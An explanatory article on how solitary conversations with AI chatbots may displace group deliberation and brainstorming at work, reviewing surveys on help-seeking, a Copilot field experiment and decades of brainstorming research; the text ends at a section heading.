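# What is lost when solitary AI conversation replaces group deliberation and brainstorming

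## Talking to an AI alone and deliberating in a group

Teams in organizations have long developed and tested plans by meeting to list possible approaches to a problem, pool what they know, and argue over which approach to take. With chatbots such as ChatGPT, an employee can now do a version of this work alone, by describing the problem to an AI model and discussing it until they have a plan. Researchers in psychology, management and computer science study how the two ways of working differ, and what an organization gains and loses when conversations with AI replace group discussion.

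A hypothetical manager at a company that makes commercial coffee machines has to propose how the company should start selling in Poland. A year ago the manager would have spent an hour discussing the question with someone from sales, someone from finance, an engineer, and the head of repairs. This year the manager describes the product and the market to a chatbot after dinner, asks for options, picks one, and by eleven o'clock has developed it into a twelve-page plan with a budget and a timetable. The plan may well be better written than anything the meeting would have produced, and it took nobody else's time.

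In the meeting, five people with different jobs and histories would have suggested options. The salesperson might have pushed for a local distributor, and the engineer for a cheaper machine aimed at small cafés. In the evening session, the list may be longer, but a single model generates all of it from the manager's framing of the question.

The head of repairs knows that the spare-parts warehouse has no room until spring. Nobody has written this down, and the manager has no reason to ask about it. In a meeting, the head of repairs might have mentioned it as soon as somebody proposed a launch date. The AI model can draw only on its training, what it can look up, and what the manager types or attaches. Some companies connect their AI tools to internal files and messages, which helps with facts that someone has recorded but would not reveal the warehouse problem.

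The finance colleague also had a reason to challenge the budget, because they would have had to live with it. The manager can ask the model for objections and will get a list, including some good ones. But the manager decides whether to ask and which objections to take seriously, and nobody else is there to press a point the manager would rather drop.

Finally, after a meeting, five people would have known why the company had ruled out, say, buying a local competitor. After the evening with the chatbot, the colleagues receive a finished document and do not see the options the manager discarded or the assumptions that went in at the start. Josette Gevers, who studies team effectiveness at Eindhoven University of Technology, gave a smaller example in a talk that Brouwers (2026) reported in *AI can make everyone work faster. What happens to the team?* Two fictional software developers, Bob and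 Inge, would normally ask each other for help when they got stuck. Each asks an AI model instead, gets a sensible answer and finishes sooner, but their solutions turn out to be incompatible when they try to combine them.

The manager still has good reasons to prefer the chatbot. Asking a colleague for help takes the colleague's time, can create a sense of debt, and reveals that the person asking could not manage alone. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) use the term "help-seeker's dilemma" for weighing these drawbacks against the benefits of help. Asking an AI model in private avoids most of the drawbacks.

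### One model, many users

A language model is a program that generates text one word, or part of a word, at a time. It uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to calculate how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". At first, the model's completions are largely random. Training on millions of sentences adjusts the weights little by little until plausible endings such as "right", "around" and "back" become likely.

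The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build AI systems in stages. In pre-training, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, which gives it a broad base of information. In post-training, they refine the model, partly by rewarding outputs that match human preferences and penalizing those that don't. A product such as ChatGPT combines one or more models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

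Everyone who uses the same version of a model gets answers produced by the same weights. If five managers at five companies ask it how to enter the Polish market, they are much like five firms that have all hired the same consultant. Their answers will still differ somewhat, because each manager supplies different details and because, as OpenAI notes, a model picks its words partly at random. But if their questions are similar, an answer that is likely for one manager will tend to be likely for the others. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that answers overlap heavily in practice, even between models from different developers, but Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) contest the evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*

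### Conversation, brainstorming and scrutiny

The manager's evening is an example of solitary AI conversation, in which one person develops an idea or plan with an AI model and colleagues do not see the exchange. Some newer tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Tag, place the model in a shared workspace where colleagues can read the exchange. A manager using one of those tools would not be having a solitary conversation in this sense, even if the model were the same.

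In group deliberation, people exchange information and reasons to reach a decision together. Brainstorming has the narrower purpose of producing as many ideas as possible, and group members withhold criticism while generating them. Alex Osborn, an American advertising executive, popularized the method in the 1950s. Monash University's *Brainstorming*, a marketing dictionary entry, still places evaluation after all the ideas have been shared.

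A brainstorming session that follows the rules therefore provides no scrutiny until it is over. Scrutiny here means that someone able and willing to find a plan's faults tests it before the organization adopts it. Either condition can fail. The engineer may be willing to criticize the plan but know nothing about Polish tax law, and a junior analyst may spot the error in the budget but keep quiet.

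### The quality of an idea and the diversity of a pool

Idea diversity measures how different the ideas in a collection are from one another, while quality is a property of each idea on its own. Five excellent plans for entering Poland that all depend on a local distributor are high in quality but low in diversity, and all five will fail if distributors turn out to be the wrong route.

Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, give a statistical account of why an organization should look at the whole pool of ideas. A company looking for a new product will develop only a few of the ideas it collects, so it would prefer 99 bad ideas and one outstanding idea to 100 good ones. They treat each idea as a random draw from a distribution of quality. The expected quality of the best idea depends on the number of ideas, their average quality, and how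 widely their quality varies. The group must also be able to recognize the best idea, which is a separate skill.

Generating more ideas raises the expected quality of the best one, but only if the ideas are independent. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 independent ideas is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is about 2.5 above it. If the 100 ideas are really 10 ideas, each worded in ten slightly different ways of equal merit, the expected best falls back to about 1.5, although the list is just as long and its average quality is the same. A loss of diversity can therefore make the best idea worse without anyone noticing a problem in any single idea.

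Variance in Girotra and colleagues' account means variation in the quality of ideas, and it should not be treated as a measure of their diversity. Quality can range from careless to superb across ten versions of the distributor plan, and it can vary little across ten unrelated plans if all of them are mediocre.

### Choosing the right comparison

Whether the manager should have called the meeting depends on how it would have compared with the evening with the chatbot. Early research on generative AI, however, mostly compared individuals who had AI with individuals who had no help. Suppose expert judges would give the manager's unaided plan 5 points out of 10 and the plan from the chatbot session 7. The AI model clearly helped, but those two scores wouldn't show whether the meeting would have produced a plan that scored 6 or one that scored 8.

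Studies of the subject use four arrangements: a person alone, a person alone with AI, a group, and a group with AI. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, includes all four. Participants spent a day working on real product problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, with or without a tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one commercial specialist and one research and development specialist. Experts then scored the quality of each proposal without knowing which arrangement it came from.

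The analysis estimates how much each of the other arrangements differs, on average, from a baseline of people who worked alone without AI. The difference is β₁ for a pair without AI, β₂ for a person with AI, and β₃ for a pair with AI. Subtracting one of these from another gives the average difference between those two arrangements.

| Comparison | Quantity | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Alone with AI, against alone | β₂ | Does AI help someone who would otherwise have no help? |
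| Alone with AI, against a group | β₂ − β₁ | Does a person with AI do as well as colleagues working together? |
| Group with AI, against a group | β₃ − β₁ | Does a group do better when it adds AI? |
| Group with AI, against alone with AI | β₃ − β₂ | Does someone who already has AI do better with colleagues? |

A manager choosing between the chatbot and the meeting needs to know β₂ − β₁. Many managers will use the chatbot anyway and are only deciding whether to involve colleagues as well, so they need to know β₃ − β₂. A large β₂ is not enough to answer either question. *Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough* (2025) compares brainstorming groups that use AI with groups that do not, and also with individuals who use AI. The groups that use AI could do better than one of these and worse than the other.

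A group also takes more of people's time than an individual does. The manager's meeting would have taken five person-hours, and the evening took perhaps three. Five people will usually list more ideas than one person, whether or not talking helps them. Researchers account for this by forming a nominal group, in which people work separately and the researchers pool their ideas afterwards. They then compare five people who talk for an hour with five who work apart for an hour, so any difference must come from the interaction.

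Researchers also need nominal groups to find out whether AI use narrows the range of plans across a company or an industry, because one manager's plan cannot show this. They have to pool plans from many people who each used AI alone and measure whether those plans are more alike than the plans of people who worked without AI.

The nominal group is a better baseline for judging how well people produce ideas than for judging decisions that depend on facts held by different people. If the manager and the four colleagues each wrote a plan in a separate room, four of the five plans would still have a launch date that the warehouse could not support. Pooling the plans would not correct those four unless somebody compared them and asked why one date was different.

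### What colleagues can contribute

Colleagues can improve a plan in three main ways. They offer varied ideas because they differ in training, experience and interests. Each may know something the others don't, such as the state of the warehouse. And those who disagree with the plan can criticize it. Gevers argues, in the talk that Brouwers reported, that asking colleagues for help builds the trust they need to challenge each other's thinking.

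Groups often fail to deliver these benefits. Members can forget ideas while waiting to speak, or withhold them for fear of a bad reaction. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, note that groups struggle to combine what their members know, let a few members dominate, and settle on an option too early. They cite the 9/11 Commission, which concluded that several agencies had each held clues to the plot, but a culture of restricted information sharing kept any of them from putting the clues together.

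The coffee-machine meeting could have gone the same way on a small scale. The manager might have opened with a preferred option, the salesperson might have talked for half the hour, and the head of repairs might have left without mentioning the warehouse. In that case, the company lost very little when the manager stayed home and used the chatbot instead.

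## Whether AI use is displacing conversation among colleagues

Surveys suggest that many employees do something like what the coffee-machine manager did on a smaller scale, taking many small questions to an AI model instead of a colleague. An experiment with hypothetical scenarios suggests that people who have used AI to brainstorm are less inclined to consult someone else about their ideas. Formal meetings seem more stable. In a large field experiment, access to an AI tool from 2023 and 2024 did not clearly change the time people spent in them.

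Displacement occurs when an employee asks an AI model a question they would otherwise have asked a colleague. Heavy use of AI does not by itself show this. In Anthropic's (2025) study of its own staff, one employee reported asking far more questions than before and taking 80 to 90 percent of them to Claude, the company's AI model. Suppose this person used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks sixty in all. If 85 percent go to Claude, colleagues would still get nine, and nearly all the questions to Claude would be ones the employee would not have asked anyone before.

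To measure displacement, researchers need to know what the same or similar people would do without AI. Ideally they would give an AI tool to a random half of a workforce and record whom everybody talks to. The field experiment comes closest. The scenario experiment also used random assignment, but it measured what people said they would do. Most of the other evidence is employees' descriptions of their own habits.

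### Meetings and email

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that Microsoft ran with 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A random half of the 7,137 participants received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds a language model to Microsoft's email, video-meeting and document software. For six months, the software logged how long people in both groups spent on email and in meetings, so the results do not depend on anyone's memory.

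Workers with access to Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, an average that includes people who hardly opened the tool. The researchers estimate that those who used it in at least half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, or 31 percent of the time the average participant had previously spent on it.

Participants spent less time on email with Copilot, but apparently did not have less contact with colleagues. They had been replying to between 13 and 14 email threads a week, and Copilot made no clear difference to that number.

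Time in video meetings rose by about five minutes a week, from a little over five hours, but chance could explain the difference. The margin of error runs from roughly no change to an increase of ten minutes, so a decrease is unlikely. Time in recurring meetings did not clearly change either. Workers with Copilot were half a percentage point more likely to join a meeting late or leave early.

This is the strongest evidence on actual behavior, but it may be a poor guide to offices in late 2026. The models were much weaker then, and people were still learning what to do with them. The average participant with access used Copilot in only 41 percent of the weeks. The median participant had just one close coworker who also had it, and dropping a meeting takes a team's agreement, unlike changing how one handles email. Participants in both groups could also use other AI tools such as ChatGPT, which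 would have made the groups more alike. The logs also don't record what people discussed or the questions they asked each other in person.

A more recent survey, *When AI Joins the Team!* (Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026), asked 152 software professionals, all of whom used AI tools, how they used AI to communicate and align their work, and how often they did the same with teammates. Heavier use of AI for coordination was associated with better communication, and the survey found no link between such use and how often teammates interacted. People who used AI more to find expertise also reported consulting their peers more.

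That last result counts against displacement, but it is a correlation between self-reports. Developers who like to ask for help may ask both their colleagues and the AI model. Everyone in the sample uses AI, so the study also cannot show how these teams compare with teams that never adopted it. Neither study suggests that AI has reduced formal coordination, but this evidence is limited because the better study is old and the newer one is weak.

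### Brainstorming

A drop in brainstorming would be hard to see in meeting logs, because colleagues often try out ideas while doing something else. Chow and colleagues studied the question by asking 248 knowledge workers in the United States to imagine themselves in situations described in short vignettes. Each participant rated about ten vignettes, giving 2,444 ratings in total.

The vignettes concerned a presentation due the same day. In some, the participant had done a task without AI, and in others with an AI assistant. There were four kinds of task:

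- brainstorming
- proofing, or getting feedback on the work
- search, or finding information
- assurance, or getting support for one's own view of the work.

After each vignette, participants rated on a 5-point scale whether they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback. The average of the three ratings measured their intention to seek help.

Across all tasks, that intention was 0.24 points lower when the participant had used AI. The drop was largest for brainstorming, at 0.41 points, followed by proofing at 0.26. The drops for assurance (0.17) and search (0.12) could be due to chance.

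Without AI, participants wanted a colleague's input on brainstorming almost as much as on assurance, the most social of the four tasks. With AI, that interest fell almost to the level for search, the task where they least wanted a colleague's view. One participant expected better ideas from the AI model than from coworkers.

Looking things up is a common use of AI, yet search changed little, probably because of the experiment's design. In both versions of a search vignette, the participant had already looked for the information before the question about the colleague came up. The experiment therefore measured whether people would still involve a colleague after working on a task, not whom they would have asked first.

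Chow and colleagues also compared having the AI model do the whole task with having it only assist, and found no clear difference. Giving the assistant access to the company's internal documents and messages also made no difference on average. This is a little surprising, because an assistant with that access could answer more of the questions people would otherwise ask a colleague.

Intended help-seeking was 0.31 points lower when the participant used AI privately than when colleagues could see the exchange in a shared workspace. The AI vignettes were split about evenly between private and shared use, so the overall drop of 0.24 points implies a drop of roughly 0.4 points for private use and only about 0.1 for shared use. On this evidence, most of the effect comes from solitary AI conversations like the coffee-machine manager's.

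Participants explained the difference by saying that, with a shared exchange, they would not have to explain the problem from the beginning or reveal that they had used AI. The colleague could also see that they had already tried to solve it. A shared workspace may therefore be a way to bring colleagues back into the conversation, although in these vignettes it also spared participants the awkwardness of admitting a problem.

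Junior staff scored about 0.5 points lower than managers in the vignettes with AI, and Chow and colleagues conclude that junior staff's relationships with coworkers are more vulnerable. The evidence for this is weak because only 21 participants were managers and the comparison leaves out the vignettes without AI. Junior staff might be less inclined to ask for help whether or not they use AI.

The main result is more solid, because the researchers varied the use of AI while holding the task and the colleague constant. But it concerns intentions, and someone who says they would ask a colleague may not do so an hour before a deadline. The participants also already used AI at least a few times a week and did not distrust it, so others might react less strongly. Even after the drop, the average rating for brainstorming remained above the middle of the scale, meaning that participants on the whole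 still leaned towards involving a colleague.

### Small questions

The evidence on everyday questions is much more plentiful but weaker in design. The largest survey, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School. The researchers report that about half of employees regularly use AI to complete work rather than collaborating with peers or supervisors.

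This figure comes from a question about how often people had "used AI rather than collaborating with or involving others to get work done". Thirty percent answered never, 22 percent rarely, and 48 percent sometimes, often or very often. "Regularly" somewhat overstates the last group's answers, since it includes people who do this only sometimes.

The 48 percent is probably also a share of AI users rather than all employees. Elsewhere in the survey, 27 percent of employees said they never intentionally used AI at work. If the 30 percent who answered "never" included these employees, then almost everyone who used AI had at some point chosen it over working with others, which is hard to believe. If only AI users answered the question, the 48 percent would be about 35 percent of all employees.

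In the same survey, 42 percent of employees in workplaces that use AI said it had increased communication and collaboration overall, 19 percent said it had reduced them and 39 percent said it had no effect. These answers are compatible with the first set, because someone can use AI in place of a colleague on one task and spend the time saved working with colleagues on another. But given these answers, the 48 percent is not evidence that collaboration has fallen overall.

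A more recent survey, published by Harvard Business Review in October 2026, asked just over 1,000 full-time desk workers in the United States about this kind of substitution in more detail. The Stanford Social Media Lab conducted it with BetterUp Labs, whose parent company sells workplace services and so has a commercial interest in showing that teams need help. According to SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026), 83 percent of respondents said AI takes the place of a teammate when they need quick information, but only 37 percent said the same about a routine conversation or check-in.

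Two other surveys put the question differently. MyIQ, a company that offers intelligence tests and cognitive training, surveyed more than 22,000 employees in June and July 2026, and FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* covers the results. HR Reporter's *Why ask a colleague when you can ask Claude?* describes a smaller set of findings from Australia. The shares vary widely:

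| Source | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmarterArticles, on BetterUp and Stanford | US desk workers | AI takes a teammate's place for quick information | 83% |
| FM magazine, on MyIQ | Regular AI users | They ask a chatbot things they would once have asked a colleague | 74% |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Employees, probably AI users | They at least sometimes use AI instead of involving others | 48% |
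| SmarterArticles, on BetterUp and Stanford | US desk workers | They habitually go to AI rather than colleagues | 20% |
| HR Reporter, on the Australian survey | Employees | They ask AI for work advice before a manager or colleague | 1 in 7 |

Much of the variation comes from differences in the survey questions. The shares are high when the question is whether people ever use AI in this way or use it for quick facts, and low when it is whether AI is their first choice. People now take some questions to AI that they used to take to colleagues, but most have not made AI their default. The MyIQ figure also covers only regular users. Chow and colleagues cite a 2026 Gallup figure that 30 percent of US employees use AI in their role at least a few times a week.

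In the BetterUp and Stanford survey, 49 percent said that teammates come to them less often because those teammates go to AI first. This is much higher than the 20 percent who habitually go to AI themselves. Both figures could be accurate, since one person who stops asking can leave several colleagues with fewer questions. But respondents can only guess whether a colleague who stops asking has turned to AI or has just learned the job.

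Werdmuller (2026), in *AI can weaken relationships between people*, summarizes the survey's most worrying result as a drop of at least 20 percent in trust and coordination when people ask AI instead of a colleague. The survey is correlational, so it cannot establish that asking AI caused the lower trust and coordination. People who already distrust their teammates have a good reason to ask a chatbot instead, which would produce the same pattern. MyIQ also states that its findings do not establish that AI use directly weakens relationships.

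In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Employees had begun asking Claude first when they had questions they used to take to colleagues. Yet about half reported no change in how their teams collaborated. One said they relied on their team 80 percent less because of Claude, but that the remaining 20 percent was crucial and they still talked to colleagues about it.

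These employees work for the company that makes Claude, their answers were not anonymous, and those with strong views may have been more likely to take part. Anthropic warns that the results probably do not apply to other organizations. Still, the results show how small questions can move to AI while colleagues keep collaborating on larger matters. Together with the surveys, they make it likely that AI has displaced some small questions to colleagues. How many is uncertain, because nobody in these studies counted the questions before and after people began using AI.

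### Why people ask an AI model first

Most of the reasons people give are practical. In the Australian survey, 57 percent of employees cited speed, 44 percent convenience and 44 percent better answers. SmarterArticles also reports a 2025 Microsoft survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries. The most common reason they gave for choosing AI over a colleague was that it is available at any hour (42 percent), followed by speed and quality (30 percent) and ideas on demand (28 percent).

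Some workers also turn to AI to avoid embarrassment or guilt. An Anthropic employee was glad not to feel bad about taking up a colleague's time. Chow and colleagues cite research by Zhai and Qu in which workers who took a problem to AI instead of a colleague felt more independent and less indebted. These feelings led them to seek more help from AI later, so the habit may reinforce itself.

Some of the conversations people avoid may be less unpleasant than they expect. According to a passage Werdmuller quotes from the Harvard Business Review article, people consistently underestimate how much they will enjoy talking to someone.

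AI use still has real benefits, including for colleagues. An engineer who used to answer the same question about a configuration file five times a week can now finish work without interruption. A new employee can ask a basic question six times without anyone finding out. Some of these questions would never have reached a colleague, so the team loses nothing when someone asks an AI model.

The harder cases are questions that also kept colleagues informed about each other's work. A senior engineer at Anthropic found it sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but said they now got better answers and learned faster. With fewer questions, the senior engineer hears less about what junior staff are working on and where they are stuck. In the MyIQ survey, 46 percent of respondents said they now know less about how their colleagues think and approach problems.

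## What group brainstorming adds and what it costs

If chatbots lead employees to brainstorm less with colleagues, how much an organization loses depends on how well its group sessions worked. Experiments since 1958 suggest that group brainstorming works less well than many people believe. People who talk in a group usually produce fewer ideas than the same number working separately, and often only about half as many.

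### Osborn's rules and the first test

Wattendorf (1977), in *Brainstorming to Increase Alternative Generation*, a thesis for the US Army's staff college, lists Osborn's four rules for a session:

- Nobody criticizes an idea, and the group records all of them.
- Wild ideas are welcome, because a silly suggestion may lead someone else to a useful one.
- The group aims for as many ideas as possible, on the assumption that a longer list will contain more good ones.
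- Members build on and combine each other's ideas.

Osborn claimed in 1957 that the average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. He recommended that people work individually, then as a group, then individually again. Because his claim was about output per person, a fair test has to compare a talking group with a nominal group, which is the same number of people working alone with their ideas pooled afterward.

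Donald Taylor, Paul Berry and Clifford Block ran that test at Yale and published it in 1958. Twelve groups of four men and 48 men working alone worked on the same three problems under the brainstorming rules. The researchers then randomly sorted the 48 individuals into twelve nominal groups and counted ideas shared by several members only once. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) reports that the nominal groups had nearly twice as many different ideas as the talking groups. The nominal groups also did better on unique ideas and on three scores that gave more weight to better ideas.

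The talking groups did produce more ideas than a single person working alone. Everyone leaves with a longer list than they could have written themselves, which may be one reason brainstorming feels productive. In a 1994 review, Stroebe and Diehl attributed the lasting faith in group discussion to an "illusion of group effectivity".

In 1987, Diehl and Stroebe listed 22 experiments of this kind. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them. The other four, which all used groups of only two people, found no difference. Most participants in such research are students, but Dunnette, Campbell and Jaastad (1963), in *The effect of group participation on brainstorming effectiveness for 2 industrial samples*, studied 48 research scientists and 48 advertising staff at the Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company, who also produced more when they worked apart. Wattendorf designed a small comparison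 to address the main criticisms of the earlier experiments, and individuals still did better.

The evidence on quality is less clear. Nominal groups did better in all six studies that added up the quality ratings of every idea, but that total rises with the number of ideas. Studies that measured average quality found no consistent pattern. A talking group mainly loses quantity, which reduces its chances of finding an outstanding idea.

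### Why talking groups produce fewer ideas

Researchers have proposed three main explanations. The first is production blocking, in which ideas are lost because only one person can speak at a time. Suppose the engineer in the coffee-machine meeting thinks of something while the salesperson is talking. By the time there is a gap, the engineer may have forgotten the idea or decided it is no longer relevant, and has had less chance to think of another.

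Fear of being judged, which psychologists call evaluation apprehension, leads people to keep ideas to themselves. Osborn's rules forbid spoken criticism, but colleagues can still judge silently. People are also tempted to free ride, or let others do the work, when only the group's total counts, because nobody will notice who contributed little and any one person's ideas may seem unnecessary.

All three suspected causes would make a talking group do worse than a nominal group, so repeating the Yale comparison could not separate their effects. Diehl and Stroebe varied the causes directly in four experiments in Tübingen, Germany.

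They tested free riding first. They asked 48 schoolboys how to improve relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers", and had them work for 15 minutes either alone or in groups of four. Half of the boys expected the researchers to assess each person's output, and half expected them to assess only the combined output of four people. Expecting personal assessment raised the talking groups' output from 24 ideas to 32, but it also raised the nominal groups' output from 65 to 84. If free riding were the main problem, the talking groups should have caught up.

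Two further experiments examined fear of evaluation. In one, 36 psychology students brainstormed alone. Some believed judges were rating them from behind a one-way mirror, and others believed a psychology class would watch them on video. Students with no audience averaged about 47 ideas per topic, compared with about 26 for those who believed they had either audience.

Being judged can clearly suppress ideas, but that does not prove it causes the gap between talking and nominal groups. If group members already fear each other's judgment, an outside audience should affect them less than it affects people working alone. Diehl and Stroebe tested this with 64 students. Talking groups averaged 41 ideas and nominal groups 82. The audience affected talking groups less, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. The experiment had only two groups in each of its eight conditions, so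 it could have missed a real effect of fear.

The last experiment tested production blocking by imposing it on people who were not in a group. Diehl and Stroebe put students in separate rooms with microphones and a panel of lights that showed when one of the others was speaking. In two conditions, students could speak only when nobody else was speaking. In one of these, they heard the others through earphones, and in the other they heard nothing. In another condition, students had the same lights but could ignore them. Sixty students took part, with three sets of four people in each condition.

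| Arrangement | Had to wait to speak | Heard the others | Ideas per four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking group | Yes | Yes | 56 |
| Separate rooms, lights obeyed | Yes | Yes | 38 |
| Separate rooms, lights obeyed | Yes | No | 46 |
| Separate rooms, lights ignored | No | No | 103 |
| Alone, no lights | No | No | 106 |

Students who had to wait their turn produced less than half as many ideas, even when they could not hear each other. Neither fear of what the others would think nor the distraction of listening to them can explain that result. Everyone in this experiment expected to be assessed individually, so free riding may still play a small part in ordinary groups.

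Talk filled only 73 percent of the talking groups' sessions, so they did not simply run out of time. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in short-term memory, so someone who is keeping one ready has less room to develop the next. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx, in *Production blocking and idea generation*, likewise proposed that having to wait before expressing an idea interferes with thinking, and they studied this by simulating the wait for people at computer terminals. Diehl and Stroebe also suggest that a person alone feels obliged to fill the 15 minutes, while a group member can relax and let others talk.

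Brian Mullen, Craig Johnson and Eduardo Salas came to a different view of the causes in a 1991 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments. They confirmed that talking groups do worse than nominal groups in both quantity and quality of ideas. The loss was greater in larger groups, when an experimenter was present, when participants spoke their ideas instead of writing them, and when members of the nominal group had worked alone rather than side by side. They concluded that this pattern fits social causes better than it fits production blocking, and that it contradicts free riding.

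Critics replied that too few studies had varied these conditions for a meta-analysis to settle the matter. Some of the pattern also fits more than one explanation, since a larger group, for instance, means both a bigger audience and a longer wait to speak. The experiment with the lights was small, but it varied the waiting directly and found a very large effect, so it is the better evidence that blocking matters. Fear of evaluation probably adds to the loss, especially at work, where one's boss may be listening.

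### Writing first, typing together and working alone first

If waiting is the main problem, the remedy is to let people record ideas as soon as they have them, which is easy to do in writing. Diehl and Stroebe cite a 1974 experiment by Warren Street in which groups of three produced more when each member wrote down their own ideas than when they dictated them to a recorder. In the coffee-machine meeting, five minutes of silent writing at the start would have let the engineer record ideas before the salesperson took up half an hour.

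In electronic brainstorming, group members type at the same time and can read each other's ideas on their screens. Nobody has to wait to speak, and a person who is stuck can look at the others' ideas for a prompt. This should help large groups most, because the disadvantage of spoken sessions grows with group size. Diehl and Stroebe cite a 1970 study in which the gap between talking and nominal groups widened as the groups grew from five people to seven and nine.

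However, when Stroebe and Diehl reviewed ways of overcoming blocking in 1994, they found that even the most successful only brought group members up to the level they would have reached working alone. A company that only wants a long list of ideas could therefore skip the meeting and collect them by email.

Most companies also want to choose among the ideas, which is a reason to use a hybrid method in which people work alone first and then meet. Girotra and colleagues tested this with 44 university students, mostly in engineering and business, who had training in generating ideas. Groups of four had 30 minutes to invent products for a sporting goods company or a maker of dormitory furnishings. Each group talked for the whole 30 minutes when inventing products for one company, and worked alone for 10 minutes and then together for 20 for the other. At the end, they had five minutes to agree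 on their five best ideas.

Groups that began with solo work averaged 28 ideas, compared with 12 for groups that talked throughout. Forty-one MBA students rated the business value of the ideas from 1 to 10, and 88 college students rated how likely they would be to buy each product.

| Average rating | Business value: talked throughout | Business value: alone first | Likelihood of buying: talked throughout | Likelihood of buying: alone first |
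|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ideas | 4.52 | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.93 |
| The five highest-rated ideas | 5.18 | 6.03 | 5.30 | 6.20 |
| The five ideas the group chose | 4.77 | 4.63 | 4.63 | 4.95 |

Working alone first raised the average idea's rating by about 0.3 points and the ratings of the top five ideas by almost 0.9. Much of the second gain comes from the longer list of ideas, so production blocking hurts a company that will develop only a few products.

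The groups whose members had first worked alone then lost most of that gain when they chose ideas. The five they chose rated about the same as the average idea on their list, so they might have done as well by picking at random. On business value, their choices were no better than those of the groups that had talked throughout.

Girotra and colleagues also compared each group's ranking of its ideas with the panels' ratings, using a correlation where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The correlation was between 0.16 and 0.18 for groups whose members had first worked alone, and below 0.1 for groups that had talked throughout. Individuals' rankings of their own ideas before the discussion were more accurate than either type of group's rankings. A team could therefore ask members to score ideas privately before anyone argues for a favorite.

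The result for the best ideas is tentative, because the experiment had only 11 groups and an earlier draft found the opposite. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From* reported from that draft that teams who talked throughout significantly outperformed the hybrid on the best ideas. The finding that solo work yields more ideas is much better supported, because it agrees with decades of other experiments.

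### Whether a group should hold back criticism

Osborn's ban on criticism has its own drawback if it stops colleagues from pointing out faults. Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues examined the ban in *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity* (2004), with 52 groups at the University of California, Berkeley, and 39 in Paris. Each group had five students, one of whom only took notes. The groups had 20 minutes to suggest ways to reduce traffic congestion in their area.

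The researchers asked all the groups for as many good solutions as possible. They gave some groups no further instructions. They told others that many ideas lead to good ones, and that they should say whatever came to mind and not criticize anyone's ideas. They gave the remaining groups the same encouragement, but advised them to debate and even criticize each other's ideas.

Across both countries, groups given no further instructions produced 17.9 ideas on average, groups told to avoid criticism produced 21.2, and groups told to debate produced 23.1. The order was the same in Berkeley and Paris. The difference between the debating groups and those given no further instructions is unlikely to be due to chance, but the debating groups were also encouraged to produce many ideas and speak freely, which could account for some or all of their advantage.

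The cleaner comparison is between the two sets of groups that differed only in the advice they were given about criticism. The debating groups produced 1.9 more ideas, or 9 percent, but the difference could be due to chance.

Nemeth and colleagues found a statistically significant advantage for debate on a broader measure. After the session, they asked each student for any unexpressed or new ideas. They added these to a quarter of the group's total, which gave 7.44 ideas per person with debate and 6.85 without criticism. But this analysis treats the students as separate cases even though members of a group share most of their score, so it makes the result look more certain than it is.

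The experiment is therefore weak evidence that criticism produces more ideas, and somewhat better evidence that it does little harm. Criticism may do more harm in other settings, because these students had permission to criticize and little at stake. The experiment also had no nominal groups, so it cannot show whether debate makes up for production blocking. Dissent may matter more when a group has to reach a decision than when only listing ideas.

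### What a meeting can still add

The benefit supporters of brainstorming mention most is building on other people's ideas. To measure how much this happened, Girotra and colleagues had judges compare each idea with the one before it on three features, including the type of product and its main benefit. Consecutive ideas were a little more alike when groups talked throughout, but ideas that resembled the previous one were no better than others, and by one measure they were worse.

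This test is rough because it would miss a good idea that combined two suggestions from ten minutes earlier, and it would count a dull variation as building on someone's idea. Hearing other people's ideas may also help later, when no one has to wait for a turn. After the sessions in Berkeley and Paris, students wrote down between one and two more ideas each, including some they had held back. Osborn's advice to return to individual work after the meeting looks better supported than his claim for the meeting.

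Longer collaborations may also work differently from a half-hour session. Girotra and colleagues cite a study of patents by Jasjit Singh and Lee Fleming, who found that collaboration reduced the number of poor inventions and increased the number of very good ones, judged by how often later patents cited them. Patent records don't allow a comparison with nominal groups, so some of the advantage may come from the extra hours several people put in. Still, inventors who work together for months have time to test and discard ideas, which is more like scrutiny than brainstorming.

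A meeting may also make people more committed to a plan. The salesperson who helped choose a local distributor might work harder to find a good one. These experiments could not show whether this happens, because they ended once participants had listed or ranked their ideas. They also used topics such as traffic and unemployment, on which no participant knew a crucial fact like the state of the spare-parts warehouse.

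An AI model removes production blocking, because the coffee-machine manager can type an idea the moment it occurs. No colleague is there to judge the manager for it, either. It isn't hard to produce more ideas this way than in the meeting. But a nominal group does well because several people think about the problem independently. A solitary AI conversation has only one person in it, so the model has to supply the variety that the other four people would have brought.

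## How consulting the same AI models narrows a pool of ideas

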